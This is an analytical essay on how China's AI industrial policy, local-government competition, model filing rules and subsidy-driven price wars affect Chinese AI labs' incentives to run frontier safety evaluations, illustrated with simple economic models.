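# How China's industrial policy shapes the safety incentives of its AI labs

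## How China directs its AI industry and what frontier safety means

China's AI industrial policy consists of the plans, funds, standards and approvals that the central government and hundreds of local governments use to steer AI companies. It affects almost every stage of a large language model's development and release. A city may supply the office and some of the computing power, a state fund may hold shares in the developer, and the internet regulator has to accept the service before the public can use it. The policy's main aims are economic growth and control over information. Those aims largely determine, as a side effect, how carefully companies look for severe dangers in their strongest models.

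The state can stop a company when it wants to. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how regulators suspended the payments firm Ant Group's share offering at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. Stopping a chatbot is simpler, because the developer must file a public service with the regulator before launch.

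No national statute requires developers to check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. China had no unified AI law as of 4 November 2026, though the planning ministry had just promised to speed one up, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Legislators added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law, but it creates no new binding obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institute, has much of the skill needed to test other developers' models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found little public evidence that the laboratory has the legal authority to demand access to them before release. Officials can still ask for a test in private, and a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse, but such requests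 don't amount to a duty that companies can foresee and outsiders can check.

### Two kinds of safety and one Chinese word

Frontier safety is work to find and limit severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with cyber or biological attacks and loss of human control. Content safety means keeping a model's output within China's legal and political rules on what may be said. To check content safety, a tester asks the model a question and judges whether the answer is acceptable. Testing for frontier safety requires a dangerous-capability evaluation, in which specialists give the model tools, time and repeated attempts, sometimes with its trained refusals removed, and measure whether it provides real help in causing severe harm. A model that declines to discuss pathogens passes the content test but may still be dangerous, because a determined user can often get around a refusal.

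Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) gives an example of how much political safety can differ from frontier safety. Colville asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's cultural policy instead, while Alibaba's recommended some, with reminders about national unity. Sample test questions written to accompany a 2025 Chinese standard class such preservation work under "undermining national unity", so by that measure the two evasive answers were the safe ones. Those answers are not evidence of whether either model could write working malware. The standard lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. It also lists terrorism, so the two kinds of safety overlap somewhat, although the sample questions extend that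 heading to academic research and public artwork.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", or protection from accidental harm, and "security", or protection from deliberate harm, according to a translator's note in *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025), published by CSET, a Georgetown University centre that translates Chinese policy. In official use it has also meant public order and social stability. It can even mean growth. Singer and Sheehan cite an analysis by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." On that reading, a company that holds back a model for a month of testing does some harm to *anquan*.

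"Controllable" (可控), which often follows *anquan* in official texts, is similarly ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" (失控) of AI in his speech at the conference. Arcesati knows of no earlier mention by him, but doubts that this one reflects the concern about misaligned systems that is common among researchers abroad.

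Observers at the same conference came away with different impressions. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from contacts close to the regulators that, in practice, safety still meant security and information control. Paul Triolo saw that older, narrower meaning beginning to change. Both can be right, since Graylin was describing regulators and companies, while Triolo was mostly describing research institutes. Graylin's observation matters more here because the companies decide what to test before a launch. He found that they generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, and the rules they must follow are mainly about content.

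### The labs and the agencies

"Lab" here means a company or institute that trains its own large models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis picked nine leading Chinese labs for a review of 857 model releases. Some of these labs publish open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model and change it.

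| Lab | Owner | Home city | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Listed e-commerce and cloud group | Hangzhou | Qwen models largely open, some of the strongest closed |
| ByteDance | Private company, developer of TikTok | Beijing | Main Doubao models closed, some others open |
| Tencent | Listed games and messaging group | Shenzhen | Mixed |
| Baidu | Listed search company | Beijing | Closed at first, some flagship models now open |
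| DeepSeek | Offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer, now partly state-owned | Hangzhou | Open |
| Moonshot | Start-up with private investors | Beijing | Kimi models largely open |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | University spin-off, listed in Hong Kong | Beijing | GLM models largely open |
| MiniMax | Start-up, listed in Hong Kong | Shanghai | Largely open |
| StepFun | Start-up with outside investors | Shanghai | Mixed |

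The four large groups can pay for models with money from their other businesses. The start-ups have to earn or raise it. Graylin and colleagues report that text chatbots bring in little money in China, so a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad. DeepSeek is an exception to both patterns because it has no conventional business model and relies on its standing as a national champion. Lab leaders told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to close their weights, and that Alibaba's more closed stance was a business decision.

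The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has the most direct power over these companies, because it runs the filing system and can keep a public service off the market. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes the content tests that the CAC relies on and a broader AI Safety Governance Framework, but it cannot by itself order a lab to do anything. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has preferred to work through that framework rather than issue new binding law.

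The industry ministry mostly sets standards and promotes the sector. In August 2026, its vice minister said that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards and that several cities were trying out ethics reviews, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a state-led safety benchmark, begun that summer, targets problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. Ordinary business customers notice these faults, which are quite different from the risk of biological weapons. The sector also receives public money. In October, the ministry said that a 60-billion-yuan national AI fund had invested in a batch of projects.

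The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, coordinates investment and, in recent years, much of AI policy. It is listed second, after the CAC, among the agencies that issued the 2023 rules for generative AI. The science ministry funds research and led the first wave of AI policy, but has since lost influence to the CAC and the NDRC. The commerce ministry matters mainly because of export controls, which could determine which models a lab may offer abroad.

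City governments cannot approve a model for national release, but they can offer start-ups office space, some computing power, faster logistics and introductions to city and provincial leaders. Graylin and colleagues heard that the introductions were often the most valuable. City governments also want shares in the start-ups they help. Their officials have their own reasons to back companies likely to succeed, because their superiors judge them on growth and stability.

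### How a plan works as a signal

In China, a central plan usually sets a goal rather than giving orders, and everyone at lower levels works out what to do about it and how to get credit.

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. According to Singer and Sheehan, the science ministry responded by setting up advisory committees and channelling money to research, while provinces and cities wrote AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies, each hoping to become a national hub. Much of the money was already available, because governments created an average of 238 venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and the plan directed these funds towards AI. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent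 in 2017. The plan came out only in July, so it cannot explain all of that rise, and it probably endorsed an existing boom as much as it started one.

The current campaign, "AI+", aims to spread AI through the whole economy. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme", a rallying cry with no plan of action and no division of duties among ministries. A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, sent every province and ministry a document with numerical targets. According to CSET's translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), the use of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) is to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) lists six sectors that the campaign is to transform.

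Within four months, Chongqing, a municipality with the rank of a province, responded with more ambitious targets. *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), its general office's action plan for AI+, moved the 70 percent target up a year to 2026 and set an 80 percent target for 2027. Ministries also set their own goals in response. The manufacturing plan, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for two or three globally influential firms that dominate their ecosystems and for 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

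The central government knows that such signals draw an excessive response. At a press conference in July 2026, the NDRC's spokesman cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in the national computing network over five years, then warned against everyone rushing in at once (一哄而上), according to 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

These plans also address safety, but in weaker terms. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases AI Plus Policy*, the State Council's AI+ document calls for progress on legislation and for better security assessment and filing. It sets no figure for any of them. Chongqing's plan for 2026 to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), says that by 2030 the city should have a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan, an adoption rate above 90 percent, and a safety governance system that is "basically sound" (基本健全). Officials can publicly miss the two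 numerical targets, but it is hard to say what would count as missing the safety target. A city could also reach 90 percent adoption with models that nobody had tested for dangerous capabilities.

Companies also interpret signals from officials. Samm Sacks, in DigiChina's *Forum*, describes officials at the Shanghai conference speaking in careful general terms that companies would interpret and might benefit from following. Singer and Sheehan argue that labs once had fairly wide latitude to set their own frontier safety policies, and that closer attention from the Party may now make them wary of stepping outside its unspoken norms. This could encourage or discourage safety work, because a lab has a reason to act early if it expects Beijing to start caring about catastrophic risks, but conspicuous caution looks like a political mistake if it expects the opposite.

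Such guesses are hard because how tightly the state exercises control changes over time. In Singer and Sheehan's account, Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak or needs growth. Since early 2025 China has had both strong labs and a weak economy, so the pattern no longer gives a clear prediction.

### When a safety measure pays

A simple rule helps to compare these pressures. A lab adopts a safety measure when

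B > c + d·v

B is the measure's private benefit to the lab: avoided penalties, new customers, reputation, and favour with the state. The direct cost, c, covers staff, computing power and outside testers. The measure delays the launch by d days, and a one-day lead over rivals is worth v to the lab.

Suppose a lab has finished a model and is considering a ten-day outside test of whether the model can help with biological and cyber attacks. All numbers here are invented. The test costs 4 million yuan and each day of lead is worth 3 million, so the right-hand side is 4 + 10 × 3 = 34 million. The lab expects the test to bring 12 million from foreign customers who want to see results, 5 million in reputation and 3 million in official goodwill. No law requires the test, so running it avoids no penalty. B is therefore 20 million, which is less than 34 million, so the lab skips the test.

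If the lab does half the testing while the model is still training, the delay falls to five days and the total cost to 19 million yuan, so the test just pays. The test also pays with the full ten-day delay if there is a fine of 200 million yuan with a one-in-ten chance of enforcement, because the expected fine of 20 million raises B to 40 million. But if a price war then doubles the value of a day's lead, the cost rises to 64 million and the test no longer pays, even with the fine. Measures that cause no delay, such as signing a pledge or publishing a result some weeks after launch, avoid this problem and need only a modest B.

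Each part of the Chinese system affects particular terms. Competition among cities lowers c when it brings cheap computing power, though a lab can use that power as easily for training as for testing. It also ties official favour to growth. Price wars mostly affect v and leave less money for c. State shareholders and stock exchange listings change B through official favour, investors' opinion and penalties for misleading disclosure. Filing adds penalties to B, but these are for content failures. Filing also takes time, and a frontier test that a lab can finish during that wait adds nothing to d. Central guidance works through official favour and the expectation of future penalties, and voluntary commitments work through reputation. Open weights can raise B by winning users, but they also let rivals copy a model quickly, which changes the value of a day's lead. Export controls can add delay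 or a penalty of their own.

American chip restrictions belong in c, because a lab short of computing power has to run tests with computing power it would otherwise use for training or paying users. Several people told Graylin and colleagues that labs in this position are more likely to cut corners. This is plausible, but the people who said it want more chips, so they have an interest in making the argument.

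Courts as well as regulators can impose the penalties in B. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, under which harm alone does not make a provider liable. This keeps the expected penalty low where fault is hard to prove. It could also reward testing, if a lab can use its records to show that it took care.

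An epidemic or a failed power grid would harm the public far more than the lab, but B includes that harm only to the extent that courts, regulators or customers make the lab pay for it. A test can therefore be worth running for society but not for the lab. The rule also treats v as fixed, when it depends on what rivals do. A lab that pauses alone loses ten days to all its rivals. If every Chinese lab had to run the same test, each would face a penalty for skipping it and none would lose ground to the others, though all might still lose ground to American competitors.

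## How local governments compete for AI firms

A young AI company in China usually depends on its city and district governments well before a ministry notices it. What local officials want in return for their help depends largely on how they get promoted. According to the best-known theory, the promotion tournament, they compete for promotion on measured results, above all economic growth.

### The promotion tournament

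In this theory, the central government announces goals and turns some of them into numerical targets. Provinces pass the targets down to cities, which pass them to counties and districts. Some governments raise the targets along the way, as Chongqing did with those for AI adoption. Superiors then compare the officials directly below them. Because there are fewer posts at higher levels, a mayor has to outperform other mayors to be promoted, and gets little credit for a good result in a year when everyone did well. Officials therefore put their time and budgets into whatever their superiors measure.

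Suppose two mayors compete for one post. W is what the promotion is worth to a mayor, e is the mayor's effort, P(e) is the chance of winning given what the rival does, and C(e) is the cost of the effort. The mayor chooses e to make

W·P(e) − C(e)

as large as possible, which means adding effort until

W·P′(e) = C′(e).

The left-hand side is the marginal incentive, which is the prize times the effect of a little more effort on the chance of winning. If the promotion is worth 100 units, and another month spent courting AI firms raises the chance of winning by 2 percentage points, that month is worth 2 units. The mayor will spend the month that way if the burden of doing so is less than 2 units. A bigger prize strengthens the incentive, and so does a closer link between results and promotion. If superiors choose someone who used to work for them, P′(e) is near zero and even a very large prize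 produces no effort.

If two competing mayors work equally hard, each has an even chance of winning, no matter how hard they work. The public gains much more when their effort builds something new than when two cities bid for the same start-up, because the bidding mainly determines where the company has its office.

### Work that nobody measures

Mayors also have duties that their superiors can't easily measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when two tasks compete for a person's time and attention, a bigger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for instance, they may raise scores but put less effort into whatever the test leaves out. An employer who can't measure an important task may therefore do better to weaken the rewards for other tasks, or even to pay a flat wage.

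Suppose an official divides effort between attracting AI firms (a) and looking into the safety of their models (s). The second job might mean hiring people who understand the risks, asking a lab for its test results, and backing the lab if it wants to delay a launch. Each unit of a brings career credit worth p. Superiors don't measure s, so its reward, q, consists only of the official's conscience and wish to avoid a scandal. The cost of effort is

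½a² + ½s² + k·a·s

where k shows how much the two jobs get in each other's way. Setting the marginal reward of each job equal to its marginal cost gives p = a + k·s and q = s + k·a, and therefore

a = (p − k·q) / (1 − k²) and s = (q − k·p) / (1 − k²).

With k = 0.5 and q = 6, the official's effort changes with p as follows.

| Credit for attracting firms (p) | Effort on attracting firms (a) | Effort on safety (s) |
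|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 |

The official is just as conscientious in the last row as in the first, but no longer does any safety work.

This result holds only if k is positive. If k is −0.5, so that each job makes the other easier, raising p from 6 to 9 increases safety effort from 12 to 14. The sign of k depends on the kind of safety work. Persuading a lab to hold back a model slows the city's growth, at least for a while. But a testing institute may attract researchers and companies, so an official who cares only about growth could still want one.

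### Whether growth wins promotions

Researchers have disagreed for two decades about how much growth helps an official's career. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, studied the top leaders of China's provinces between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces performed better economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average performance over a leader's term mattered more than performance in any one year, which makes sense if superiors were trying to discount luck. The pattern fits the tournament theory, but it would also appear if the Party sent its favourites to provinces that were about to grow.

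In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) estimated which traits went with a higher rank among members of the Party's Central Committee. Outsiders can observe only part of that ranking, so the researchers built a database of members' careers and used a Bayesian method. They found no evidence that strong economic growth earned members a higher rank at any Party congress since the economic reforms began. Factional ties with top leaders, education and provincial revenue collection all played substantial roles.

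*Meritocracy or Patronage?* (Su and Tao, 2024) reports similar findings over a longer period. Among provincial officials from 1978 to 2020, economic performance did not improve the chances of promotion, but having worked with a central leader did. Su and Tao also argue that the tournament theory misdescribes the Party's assessment system. Work achievement is one of five aspects that assessors consider, and growth is only part of work achievement. The final rating depends on the opinions of peers, subordinates and superiors, and no formal rule links it to promotion. Each level of government assesses only the level below, so practice varies a good deal from place to place. Local officials can also easily manipulate the statistics, which makes the results close to useless for picking talent.

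*Does Performance Matter?* (Landry, Lü and Duan, 2018) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. It compares Party secretaries and government heads in provinces, prefectures and counties who took office between 1999 and 2007. Economic performance counted for more in promotions at the lower levels, even after allowing for political connections. The researchers argue that the Party can reward county leaders for results because they cannot threaten the top leadership, but must give more weight to loyalty in provinces, where a very able leader with doubtful loyalties could.

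Researchers still dispute whether economic growth is linked to officials' promotion in prefectures, the level between province and county. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), Michael Wiebe found no correlation at this level. He then re-ran the analyses in the main papers that had reported one, and concluded that their results came from data errors or disappeared after reasonable changes to the statistical model. Readers of his summary complained that he had not released his own code and data, and he agreed that he should. Wiebe did find a correlation for counties, but he does not treat it as strong evidence that the prospect of promotion causes growth.

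Together, the studies suggest that results have little or no effect on the promotion of provincial leaders and probably matter more for lower-level officials. This matters for AI because Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing rank as provinces. A Beijing mayor may depend mainly on patrons for promotion, while a district official who designs start-up subsidies has more reason to care about results.

Officials also have a revenue motive. It appears in the findings of Shih and colleagues, and Wiebe mentions it as a possible alternative to the promotion tournament. In his account, a 1994 tax reform shifted revenue to the central government, and local governments may have pursued growth to fill the gap. Their need for money has since grown, and Singer and Sheehan describe debt crises after 2022 so severe that many local governments could not pay salaries. An official who wants tax revenue will court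 AI firms even without hope of promotion, and will prefer that they launch early and grow fast.

So the dispute makes little difference to what officials want from labs today, but more to what could change their minds. If superiors reward measured results, adding a safety indicator should help. If patrons decide careers, officials will pay more attention to what their patrons seem to care about, and Xi Jinping's mention of "loss of control" in July 2026 could influence a provincial leader more than a new indicator would.

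### What cities count and pay for

According to Graylin and colleagues, regional leaders are consistently assessed on four measures: job creation, growth in business and the tax base, innovation output, and social stability. A dangerous-capability evaluation does little for jobs or for business and tax growth, since it employs a handful of specialists and may delay the income from a launch. It might prevent a disaster that threatened stability, but nobody would see that it had. Innovation is harder to measure than jobs or taxes, so officials look for something to count. Zilan Qian writes in *China's AI Landscape* that many local governments now cite the number of AI models that companies have developed and deployed in their area.

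Beijing competes openly for AI firms. In January 2026 its mayor, Yin Yong, told the municipal legislature that the number of registered and launched large models in the city had "consistently ranked highest nationwide", according to Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026). The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) puts the number at over 200, or 30 percent of the country's total. That share looks slightly high. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a national count of 748 services at the end of 2025, which would make Beijing's share about 27 percent, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same period.

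Companies in Beijing developed 92 of the city's registered models independently and made the other 109 by fine-tuning models already in the registry, which means training them further for a new purpose. Of the 201 models, 80 serve particular industries, such as tourism or education. A travel assistant built on someone else's model therefore adds as much to the city's total as a new general-purpose system.

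Qian analysed more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025 and found the same concentration on a larger scale. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang accounted for over 80 percent of model development and deployment, and the top three for over 60 percent. These places also have the most money and talent, so the pattern does not show how much their policies achieved.

The registry lists families of models, and developers rarely file again for a new version. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share one entry, as do all of Alibaba's Qwen models. Hangzhou therefore gained almost nothing in this count from the 2025 releases that made its labs famous. This limitation matters for frontier safety because a lab's latest version may be the first that can give real help with a cyberattack, yet its release would not change the figure that officials boast about.

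Cities also pay for filings. Qian reports that dozens of cities in the five leading provinces offer a one-time reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan for each filing. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens, the word fragments that models learn from. That threshold is low, since leading models train on trillions. Several local governments also give companies vouchers for computing power.

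These sums are large for a small company but negligible for Alibaba. MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing power to train its M1 model, less than Xuhui's top reward, although that figure covers only the last stage of training. The rewards probably do more to bring small firms and fine-tuned models into the registry than to change what a frontier lab does.

Cities make larger offers to the companies they most want. *The Race for Global Domination in AI* reports that Hangzhou pledged $140 million in subsidies for local AI firms, and that a month later Shanghai announced a programme of the same size, followed by an "AI innovation town" with cheap offices. Shenzhen was already spending $70 million a year. The inland city of Chengdu invested $42 million in Zhipu to get a training centre and a research facility. Public money makes bids like Chengdu's possible. Singer and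 Sheehan note that government venture funds have long invested in inland regions where private capital was absent.

Beijing's city government also sets goals for its districts. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) gives the city's target for the year in its title. In July the city issued measures on AI agents that require every district to identify its own priority, according to the municipal government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). District officials' superiors can therefore compare them on something specific.

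Cities compete for AI companies by helping them through the CAC's filing process. Beijing now gives applicants one-on-one guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Qian puts the usual wait for a newly developed model at two to five months. Cities have limited room to compete by being lax, the way some places attract factories by ignoring pollution, because the filing rules are national, so a lab can't escape them by moving from Beijing to Hangzhou.

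Faster filing slightly harms frontier safety because it leaves a lab less time to run its own tests during the wait, though two months is still enough for a ten-day test. A more serious problem is that labs usually don't file again for new versions of a model already in the registry, so those versions may have no wait.

Local competition may also make officials reluctant to question labs about safety. More than 100 models were shown at the World AI Conference in 2025, but a year later the number had fallen dramatically, and some regional champions were among those left, according to Graylin and colleagues. A city with only one strong lab left has more to lose if that lab leaves or falls behind. Moving an established lab is expensive and would lose it some of its staff, but the lab can easily put new offices and data centres elsewhere. There is no documented case of a city discouraging a lab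 from running a safety test, so this effect remains a prediction based on the incentives.

Local support could also work in favour of safety. Cheng (2025) found that local governments, as regulators, rely more on financial support than on commands to bring AI firms into line with the central government's objectives. If Beijing made frontier testing one of those objectives, cities would already have a way to encourage it. The rewards Qian describes are for filing, training and computing power, and none depends on a dangerous-capability evaluation, though other districts may have different rules.

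The size of the reward would matter. In the earlier hypothetical, a ten-day outside test would cost the lab 34 million yuan, including 30 million from delaying the launch, and bring 20 million in benefits. A bonus of 5 million yuan, equal to the highest reward for filing, would raise the benefits to 25 million, and the lab would still skip the test. The city would have to pay more than 14 million to change the decision. If the lab could run the test without delaying the launch, the test would cost only 4 million, which the 5 million bonus would cover. Bonuses like the current ones could therefore pay for testing during training or after release, but they could not easily persuade a leading lab to delay a launch.

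### Whether safety could become a veto target

Officials and companies can weigh a safety bonus against the other rewards they could earn, but an official who misses a veto target, such as social stability, loses credit for everything else. The Chinese term, *yipiao foujue* (一票否决), means "one-vote veto". Birth limits and public order have both had this status. *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (2003), by the political scientist Maria Edin, describes how such targets work at the lowest levels of government. It draws on some 150 interviews with officials and entrepreneurs, many of them in two townships in Jiangsu and Shandong.

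In the tournament model, a veto target multiplies the chance of promotion by the chance of avoiding a failure:

P = G(a)·(1 − h(s))

G(a) is the chance of promotion if nothing goes wrong, and h(s) is the probability of a failure that disqualifies the official. More safety effort lowers h. Because the two terms multiply, the official with the best growth record has the most to lose from a failure. Under an ordinary points system, an official could instead make up for a poor safety record with more growth.

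In 2004, China began setting each province ceilings for several categories of accidental death, and exceeding a ceiling would harm its officials' chances of promotion. Accidents depend partly on luck, so accurate figures should fall just above a ceiling about as often as just below it. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that far fewer reported totals fell just above a ceiling than just below it, which suggests that officials were adjusting the figures.

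The programme may still have saved lives. Provinces that also gave safety incentives to their municipal officials had larger declines in deaths, which suggests the pressure worked better when it reached the people who could act on it. Some of that decline may also reflect altered figures. A province's deaths in one year helped determine its ceiling for the next, so officials had a reason to report a few extra deaths to keep the next ceiling high. Fisman and Wang looked for evidence of this and found none.

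A veto would work less well for severe AI risks, mainly because it motivates officials most when failure is fairly likely. Suppose an official has a 30 percent chance of promotion if nothing goes wrong. If a month of work on road safety cuts the risk of exceeding the ceiling from 40 to 30 percent, it raises the chance of promotion by 3 percentage points. If a month of work on AI safety cuts the risk of a disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, the gain is 0.03 points, a hundredth as much. The AI disaster could be far worse for the country, but the official would lose the same promotion in either case.

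It would also be difficult to decide which official had failed. A road death happens in a particular county, but someone could download a model from a Hangzhou lab, remove its safeguards in another country and use it against a third. Investigators might not identify the model for months, and by then the official who supported the lab could have moved to another post. Officials would also have a strong reason to keep incidents quiet. Fisman and Wang found signs of manipulation even with deaths, which are hard to hide. A lab and its city could more easily omit a model's role in an attack from their records, so a veto on AI incidents might reduce the disclosure that frontier safety depends on.

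A veto based on procedure would avoid some of these problems. The central government could hold city leaders responsible if a local lab released a model above a certain capability level without an outside test. Officials could check this every year rather than wait for a rare disaster. Labs might choose easy tests, so somebody outside the city would need to set the tests and see the full results. The government would also need to apply the rule to new versions of models, which the present registry mostly misses.

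The veto on instability already gives officials a reason to worry about AI, but those who fear it will generally put content safety first. A chatbot that spreads a political rumour can cause trouble within hours, and everyone can see where the rumour came from, whereas a dangerous capability may go unnoticed for years.

### Safety institutes as a local asset

Some safety work helps a city compete. A respected safety institute brings researchers, publications and foreign visitors, and an official can present all of these as innovation output. Shanghai and Beijing, which have two of the strongest AI industries in China, also have some of the country's best-known safety institutions. In the multitask model, k may be negative in these cases.

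Paul Triolo, a contributor to Graylin and colleagues, judges the Shanghai AI Laboratory to be the most technically capable of them. It develops its own language models, the InternLM family, so its staff have experience with the training systems and internal data that a serious evaluation requires. It also runs OpenCompass, a platform that tests open and closed models on hundreds of benchmarks. Its AI45 programme covers interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), the safety of robots and the risks of using AI in science. The laboratory has also published a framework for managing frontier risks. At the 2026 conference, its director, Zhou Bowen, presented a process for testing models and agents, including their use of tools, from development through deployment.

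Triolo sees a division of labour in which Shanghai builds much of the testing infrastructure and Beijing defines which risks to test for. Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has developed ForesightSafety Bench as part of research that extends to autonomous agents and to catastrophic and existential risks. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance works on international evaluation standards and cooperation between countries.

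Cities gain prestige from AI safety work. Shanghai hosts the annual World AI Conference and the headquarters of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in July 2026. A city that wants to be an international centre for AI governance has a reason to support people who can discuss catastrophic risk seriously. Those people also help local labs, because a local evaluator with established methods could run tests more cheaply and quickly than a company that had to build its own.

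Even if a city hosts an institute, local labs may not use it. Evaluators still seem to need a lab's consent to access its unreleased models, and companies may hesitate to give the Shanghai AI Laboratory access because it develops its own models and has commercial interests. Rivalry between cities could also make Hangzhou's labs less willing to trust an evaluator with ties to Shanghai. And an institute that depended on Shanghai's support would have a conflict of interest if it found a serious danger in a model from MiniMax or StepFun, which are both Shanghai start-ups.

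Cities could tie some of the money they already spend on AI firms to evaluations by the institutes. A district could pay part of its filing reward only after a lab completes an outside evaluation, or issue compute vouchers that labs could use only for such evaluations. Neither measure would require a national AI law. The city would have to accept tests from evaluators elsewhere so that labs would not have to trust the local one.

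## Subsidies, surplus capacity and price wars

A city can benefit from paying a subsidy to attract a start-up. When dozens of cities do this, the country may end up with more companies than its customers can support, and each earns less. The result is overcapacity, meaning that firms can produce more than they can sell at prices that cover their costs. Chinese officials call the competition that follows involution (*neijuan*), in which every firm spends more and none gets ahead for long. A lab in this competition has less money for safety tests, though it is harder to say whether it also has less reason to run them.

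### How an entry subsidy thins margins

The Cournot model, named after a nineteenth-century French economist, describes firms that all sell the same product. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. Suppose the price exceeds the cost of making one unit by 12 − Q, where Q is the output of all firms together. A firm that produces q then earns (12 − Q)·q. It expands until the profit on one more unit only just makes up for the lower price on everything else it sells, which happens when 12 − Q = q. With n identical firms, Q = n·q, so

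q = 12 / (n + 1) and profit per firm = (12 / (n + 1))².

Entering the market costs 9. Three firms enter and earn 9 each, which just covers that cost. A fourth would reduce each firm's earnings to 5.76, so it stays out. If cities pay 5 of the entry cost, a firm needs to earn only 4, and five firms enter.

| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 3 | 5 |
| Total output | 9 | 10 |
| Price above unit cost | 3 | 2 |
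| Profit per firm, before entry cost | 9 | 4 |
| Share of that profit taken by a safety evaluation costing 1 | 11% | 25% |

In this example, the lower price is worth 9.5 to buyers, but governments pay 25 for it, and the two extra firms spend 18 on entry to add a single unit of output.

The extra firms don't leave when business turns bad, because they can't recover their entry costs. Suppose demand weakens and the 12 in the formula falls to 6. Five firms then earn 1 each. None would have entered for that, but each still does better by staying than by closing, and the safety evaluation would now cost each firm its entire profit. If each firm also had yearly overheads of 1.5, two of the five would have to close unless their cities covered the shortfall, which a mayor may well prefer to the public failure of a local champion.

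A test that costs a quarter of a lab's profit may still be worth running, because the rule B > c + d·v doesn't include total profit. Thin margins matter when a lab can't borrow, or when it might go out of business before the benefits arrive. Both are more likely for a start-up than for Alibaba or Tencent.

The Cournot model also leaves out the race to release first. It even implies that delay costs a firm less as competition grows, since a firm that sells nothing for a tenth of the year loses 0.9 if it was earning 9 and only 0.4 if it was earning 4. Competition raises the value of a day's lead only if customers who leave during the delay stay away afterwards. That is plausible for consumer apps, where people form habits, but less so for software developers, who can often switch models with a small change to their code.

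A compulsory test would work differently, because firms would count it as part of the cost of entering. With the subsidy in place, a firm would need to earn 5 instead of 4, so only four firms would enter, and each would earn 5.76 before paying for the test. The rule would undo some of the crowding the subsidy caused.

### The shipbuilding precedent

Between 2006 and 2013, China's governments supported shipbuilding on a large scale, including by giving shipyards free coastal land and helping ship buyers with financing, according to the American Economic Association's *The returns to industrial policy* (2025). Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) studied the results in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, using company data from 1998 to 2014.

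Governments disclose little about such support, so the three economists inferred it from a model of how shipyards decide to enter the industry, invest, produce and leave. If yards keep opening when their expected profits would not cover the visible cost of opening, hidden support is a likely reason, and the size of the shortfall gives an estimate of how much they received. An error in the model of normal behaviour would therefore distort the estimated subsidy.

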